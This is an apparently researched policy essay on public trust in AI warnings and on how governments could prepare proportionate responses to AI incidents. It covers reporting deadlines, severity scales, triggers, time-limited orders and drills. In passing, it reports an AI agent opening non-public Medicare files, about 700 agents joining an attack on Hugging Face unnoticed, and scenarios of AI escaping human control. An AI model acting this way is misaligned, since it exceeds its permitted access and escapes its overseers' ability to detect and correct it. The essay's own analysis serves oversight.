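*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The obvious explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, though casualty figures don't record what people did when they heard a warning.

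Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with the record of tornado warnings in each person's county. A county's share of false alarms did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents had little idea what that share was and overestimated how accurate warnings were. Surprisingly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

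Both results could be right. In the counties that Lim and colleagues studied, nearly 90 per cent of warnings were false on average, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. With so little variation between counties, a real effect would be hard to detect. Respondents may also have misremembered whether they took shelter. In Simmons and Sutter's study, places with many false alarms may have been more dangerous for reasons the study did not measure.

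Forecasters also lose trust when they fail to warn people. Lim and colleagues cite research finding that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

People know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, but nobody can yet say whether Jacob Coxon was wrong about what AI could do by the end of the decade. Accurate warnings can also look false. If experts correctly gave ten unrelated disasters a 10 per cent chance each, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none happened, and the experts would probably look like alarmists.

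### Whom Americans trust with AI

Few Americans trust politicians to handle AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Asked which party they trusted to do a better job, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither would do a good job.

In an October survey, Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive groups, asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

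| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Two-thirds of the same respondents wanted more regulation. Many people therefore want rules but don't trust the politicians who would have to write them. Only about one person in five put the companies among their three choices. Independent experts came first, but "independent" is a flattering word, and respondents may have had very different people in mind. One person may see a scientist as independent while another sees the same scientist as part of the network of AI-safety groups that promoted Coxon's warning. This problem would become more serious once a government had to appoint an expert.

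### Do AI companies advertise danger?

People normally suspect a company of playing down the danger of its products, but AI companies are also suspected of exaggerating it. When they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios put it.

The Daily Wire, a conservative site, made the accusation at length in an opinion piece after Coxon resigned. Its writer argues that Anthropic gains from public fear because a dangerous product sounds powerful and because frightened politicians may pass rules that eliminate Anthropic's competitors. Passing such rules would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The writer also claims that Anthropic may have used Coxon for this purpose. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which is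 that he had help with publicity. Coxon had anticipated the accusation and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

The marketing theory is most plausible for abilities that customers want. A bank might pay more for a model that finds software flaws human experts have missed. But few people would buy a chatbot because its developer is afraid of losing control of it. The Daily Wire's writer raises this problem, asking why a company about to sell shares to the public would announce that its product might wipe out humanity.

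Large developers could profit from a burdensome law, even while complaining about it, if it hurt their smaller competitors more. A $5 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The effect depends on which developers the law covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that covers only developers above a very high threshold of computing power, would mostly burden the companies that issue the warnings. A compulsory licence for every developer would do much more to keep out small competitors.

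The warnings have also hurt the companies. In September, Axios described the leading developers as "in full panic" over public hostility. They most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Anthropic's own statements about the danger of models like Fable 5 had given officials a reason to restrict Fable 5 in June.

Axios adds that the large companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on later ones months in advance, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders can't see yet.

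If people think a company is serving its own interests both when it warns about its AI and when it reassures the public, they can't learn anything from its statements. To persuade them, the company would have to let outsiders examine its models and publish what they find, including findings that would put customers off.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September.

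The delay could mean that OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, just as it failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Or the company could have known and waited, which would be a failure to be honest with a government whose files its agent had opened. Most people would find that harder to forgive than a failure to monitor its own systems, so a company in this position has good reason to publish the date when it found out.

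In either case, Australian officials went about three months without a report that could have prompted them to check what the agent had read and close whatever gap it had used. If OpenAI knew in June, an early report might also have alerted other organisations before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Data protection law doesn't deal with this situation very well. Under Australian rules, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal data has 30 days to assess it, and must then notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. But this duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that anyone has looked at it. The developer is more likely to have a record of what its agent did. If the files contained no personal information, the rules would not apply, although the government would still want to know that an AI agent had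 accessed them.

### Does it help to admit uncertainty?

British ministers could have told the public in 1990 that BSE probably couldn't infect people but that nobody was sure. Officials often avoid such statements because they expect to lose trust by admitting what they don't know.

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in total, on whether disclosing uncertainty about a figure reduces trust. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and very little when it was given as a numerical range.

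Unemployment figures are usually off by only a small amount and frighten few readers, but estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred. A range that wide might convince people that experts know very little about the risk, which is mostly true.

Those experiments also measured trust straight after people had read the figure, whereas the British government lost trust years later, when events contradicted it. In a small experiment published in 2022, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave 328 British adults either a confident or a cautious announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, then information that conflicted with it. Trust in the government fell more among those who had read the confident version. For AI, this suggests that "we have found no sign that the agent copied any data, and we are still checking two of its five servers" is a safer statement than "no data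 was taken", even if the second sounds more reassuring at first.

### Trust and COVID-19 infections

The best-known evidence that trust matters in an emergency is a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, which compared estimated COVID-19 infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 with dozens of features of each country. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no clear link with infection rates. But among the middle- and high-income countries with suitable data, infections were lower where more people trusted the government, and lower still where more people trusted one another.

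The researchers calculated that, if these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent. The same change in people's trust in one another would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

It is quite uncertain whether trust itself reduced infections. Trusted governments may also be more competent and less corrupt, and their competence could have reduced infections even if nobody had trusted them. A comparison of countries also can't show that the individuals who trusted their government were the ones who avoided infection. The larger figure is for trust between ordinary people, which a government can do little to change during an emergency.

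Even if trust helps people act together, it is useful only when the advice is good. People who believed ministers about beef in 1990 had less reason to avoid it than people who didn't. An AI company that persuaded the public to trust it without improving its monitoring would similarly give its customers less reason to be careful.

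## Preparing a proportionate response

OpenAI took until August 2026 to notice that its agent had opened Medicare files in June. It told the Australian government in September, through a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A reporting deadline and an emergency telephone number would have helped with the slow reporting, though not with the slow monitoring, and they cost very little. Governments can also settle several other parts of an emergency response before anyone is frightened.

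### Reporting incidents

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to speed up its own research. Some employees see the danger but don't know which official to call.

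Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that kind of gap. They include regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, and inspectors inside the companies, like those in nuclear plants. The paper also recommends an AI preparedness unit, written plans for specific emergencies, and regular drills.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the reporting in more detail. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough, with test results to support each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack the power grid, and its logs showed someone getting such help, it would have to tell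 a government agency within 24 hours, even if the grid was unharmed. The agency would coordinate the emergency response and investigate the cause, and it could order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

This definition makes companies do much of the classifying in advance. It also covers near misses, which nuclear regulators already collect reports of. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of operation for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

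Lawmakers have mostly allowed more time to report incidents. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a federal bill with a seven-day deadline. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives the European deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure.

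| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | In force | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| Ortega's AI regime | Proposal | 24 hours |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Passed, but high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later | 2 to 15 days |

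Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had cut the time between when a software flaw is detected and when it is exploited from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, even 24 hours is too long to wait when an attack is possible. A short call at once and a full report later would be better.

Outsiders also need somewhere to report problems. In May 2026 a security researcher found internal cloud keys belonging to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine of his emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the exposed keys from a journalist.

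### A public severity scale

The nuclear industry has a scale that helps the public understand how serious an event is. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. An event can get a rating even if it harmed nobody, because ratings also depend on whether safety measures failed.

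Researchers have similar scales for AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In the version that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses, level 5 covers more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion to $10 trillion. The financial range is too broad to be very informative.

A scale based only on harm would also give the Hugging Face attack a low rating, although about 700 agents had joined it without their developer noticing. A public AI scale should therefore have two ratings, one for the harm done and one for the loss of control. People could then see when an event that hurt hardly anyone was still a serious warning.

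The IAEA says countries should not use its scale for rating nuclear events to trigger emergency action. Japan first rated Fukushima at 4 and did not raise it to 7 until a month later, so an evacuation that depended on the rating would have come much too late. Officials would also be tempted to choose a lower rating if a higher one automatically shut down an industry.

Ratings don't show whether AI is becoming safer. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many opportunities there were for incidents to occur. If incidents double while agents do four times as much work, the incident rate has halved.

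### Triggers for action

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that starts a response. Many existing triggers apply only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident in California only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. By then the thief may have made many copies. The World Health Organization's trigger for smallpox is better because countries must report even a single case.

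Gomez and colleagues built eight criteria and tried them on ten incidents. Under these criteria, some events, such as stolen weights or a developer's loss of control over a model, call for an international response before anyone has confirmed harm. The criteria also group small incidents that share a cause. The test produced five full escalations, two lower-level alerts and three dismissals. One of the dismissed cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which points to possible gaps in the criteria.

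Cheap measures should be triggered at a lower probability of harm than expensive ones. A report that costs $10,000 in staff time and would reduce a $100 billion loss by 1 per cent is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 100,000. For the suspension in the earlier example, the threshold was 2 per cent. Using the same threshold for both would produce either far too few reports or far too many suspensions.

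### Orders that explain themselves and end

Officials who issue an emergency order should publish or file a written statement in which they name the danger, summarise the evidence and explain why milder measures would not work. They can put secret evidence in an annex for cleared reviewers. This might take a few hours, but it would force them to notice if they had restricted a whole model because of one ability.

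The order should also expire, probably within days. The Fable 5 order had no expiry date. Renewal should require new evidence, because officials can otherwise keep extending a temporary power, as Congress did with parts of the Patriot Act. An outside panel should start work as soon as the order takes effect, with a judge to examine the law and engineers to examine the facts.

Narrow orders also depend on how systems are engineered. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a July bill that would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down. That is sensible, but developers should also be able to turn off one ability or one group of accounts, because officials will order a full shutdown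 if it is the only option.

### Rehearsals

CISA lost time in May because it had no plan for an incident involving its code repository or cloud services, and had to write one during the emergency. Replacing the exposed keys also took longer than expected. A drill could have revealed both problems.

Such a drill can be simple. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a dangerous situation. Officials should also rehearse false alarms, because people who practise only shutdowns may come to think a shutdown is always the right answer.

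Drills are useful only if somebody acts on the results. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. Many of the resulting plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later.

### What governments have adopted

The US government has now put many of these ideas into guidance. On 16 October 2026 three agencies, including CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits, and have a separate category for near misses. Under the guidance, companies should score the severity of incidents, hold drills and automatically stop agents that misbehave. Before restarting an agent, they should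 check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The guidance recommends that companies report near misses to the government, but doesn't require it. It also leaves out incidents in which an attacker hid instructions in material the agent read. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the guidance is written mainly for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He sells security services, but his complaint is fair, because a hospital needs to know what to do when someone else's agent gets into its systems.

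Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None had become law by early December.

Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident and plans a new regulator. But it has only agreed to consider making incident reporting compulsory, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report from The Guardian.

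### An illustration: a model that breaks into bank software

The following case is an illustration. The events and figures are imaginary, and no government has adopted this exact scheme.

On a Tuesday morning, a tester at a bank finds that a newly released model can break into payment software that 40 banks use. She calls the model's developer, the software's maker and CISA. The developer has 24 hours to file a first report. CISA tells bank regulators and the other 39 banks the same day. Officials tell the public that engineers are fixing a flaw, but withhold the technical details until the banks have installed the fix.

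One demonstration justifies these calls, but not an order. Government testers repeat the attack on a copy of the software that contains no real accounts, then try it with older models. The new model succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, while the best older model succeeds in none. That doesn't prove the older model is harmless, since a model that succeeds one time in seven would fail 20 times in a row almost 5 per cent of the time. But the new model has clearly made the attack easier. The developer searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone else has tried the attack.

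On Wednesday, officials estimate a 0.1 per cent chance each day of an attack that would cost $20 billion, an expected loss of $20 million a day. They compare two measures. The first blocks requests to find or exploit flaws in financial software, except those from approved defenders. The second shuts the model down.

| Measure | Expected loss prevented per day | Cost per day | Net benefit per day |
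|---|---|---|---|
| Block on certain requests | $16 million (80%) | $1 million | +$15 million |
| Complete shutdown | $19 million (95%) | $30 million | −$11 million |

The first step is the block. If the developer refuses to impose it, officials order it in writing, and the outside panel receives the evidence the same day. The order lapses after seven days unless officials produce new evidence that the danger remains. They should lift it sooner if the banks finish their repairs. On these figures, the block is no longer worth its cost once repairs have removed about 94 per cent of the danger, because it would then prevent only about $1 million of expected loss a day.

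Compared with the block, a shutdown would prevent an extra $3 million in losses a day but cost an extra $29 million a day. It would be the better choice only if the chance of an attack rose to about 1 per cent a day, for example because the logs showed criminals testing the method. If users could evade the block so easily that it prevented only 20 per cent of the loss, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 per cent. If a thief had copied the model's weights, a shutdown would not stop the thief, and officials should concentrate on repairing the banks' software.

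The estimates would be much rougher in a real emergency, but writing them down would still show reviewers which number mattered most and what officials would need to learn to change their minds.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

Biologists took an early version of this approach in 1974 with recombinant DNA, then a new technique. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

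In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. For some experiments, researchers would have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976.

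The scientists had mostly consulted one another. Harvard's plan for a higher-security laboratory alarmed some of its neighbours, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The city appointed a review board of eight residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a former mayor. They spent about 100 hours on the subject and heard scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council wrote these into law the next month. People without specialist training understood the dispute well enough to reach a sensible compromise.

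From the late 1970s, the NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because researchers had tested the feared dangers. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH also had a committee that could revise the rules as results arrived, and no laboratory had reported an illness caused by the technique.

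AI developers have much more money at stake than the biologists who voluntarily paused some genetic engineering research in the 1970s. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, whereas AI companies raise their money from investors who expect a return. AI companies also keep model weights and many test results secret, while the biologists usually published their methods. Even in the 1970s, secrecy limited what a voluntary pause could achieve, because the Soviet Union was starting a hidden weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

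Fewer companies train frontier models than there were laboratories able to combine genes, so an agreement among developers might be easier to reach. The agreement would be harder to enforce once a model was public, because hundreds of millions of people could use it, and anyone could copy it if its weights were freely available.

### Objections to a prepared plan

Companies may try to avoid having to report incidents. Ortega acknowledges that developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making few claims in their national security cases. He suggests that the government review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness that his definition is supposed to remove. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also rewards companies that don't look hard for incidents.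 Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly. It should also penalise those that fail to keep adequate logs.

Fixed rules may miss a new kind of danger. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft European guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars. Other harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the existence of such harm would never switch off, so Gomez and colleagues propose acting on an abnormal change in its rate. A plan could also let officials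 issue an order against a danger it does not list, provided that the order lapsed within perhaps 48 hours.

In the bank example, a two-day hearing before the block would have lost about $30 million in expected benefit. That is a good reason to hold the review after the order takes effect, at least when officials can easily reverse the measure. The government would need to appoint reviewers and give them security clearances in advance. Some failures will be too fast even for an order issued without prior review, so developers need automatic stops for their own agents. Participants at a US government workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

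The most troubling objection is that a standing plan may encourage the overreach it is supposed to prevent. Officials can more easily use a power with an established procedure than one that lawyers have to improvise, and they may start using it for minor problems. But the lack of a plan did not restrain them in June, when they turned to export law. They could do so again even if Congress passed a careful emergency law, because export law has fewer limits. To prevent this, Congress would have to require reasons, an expiry date and outside review for every emergency order against an AI model, whichever law officials used.
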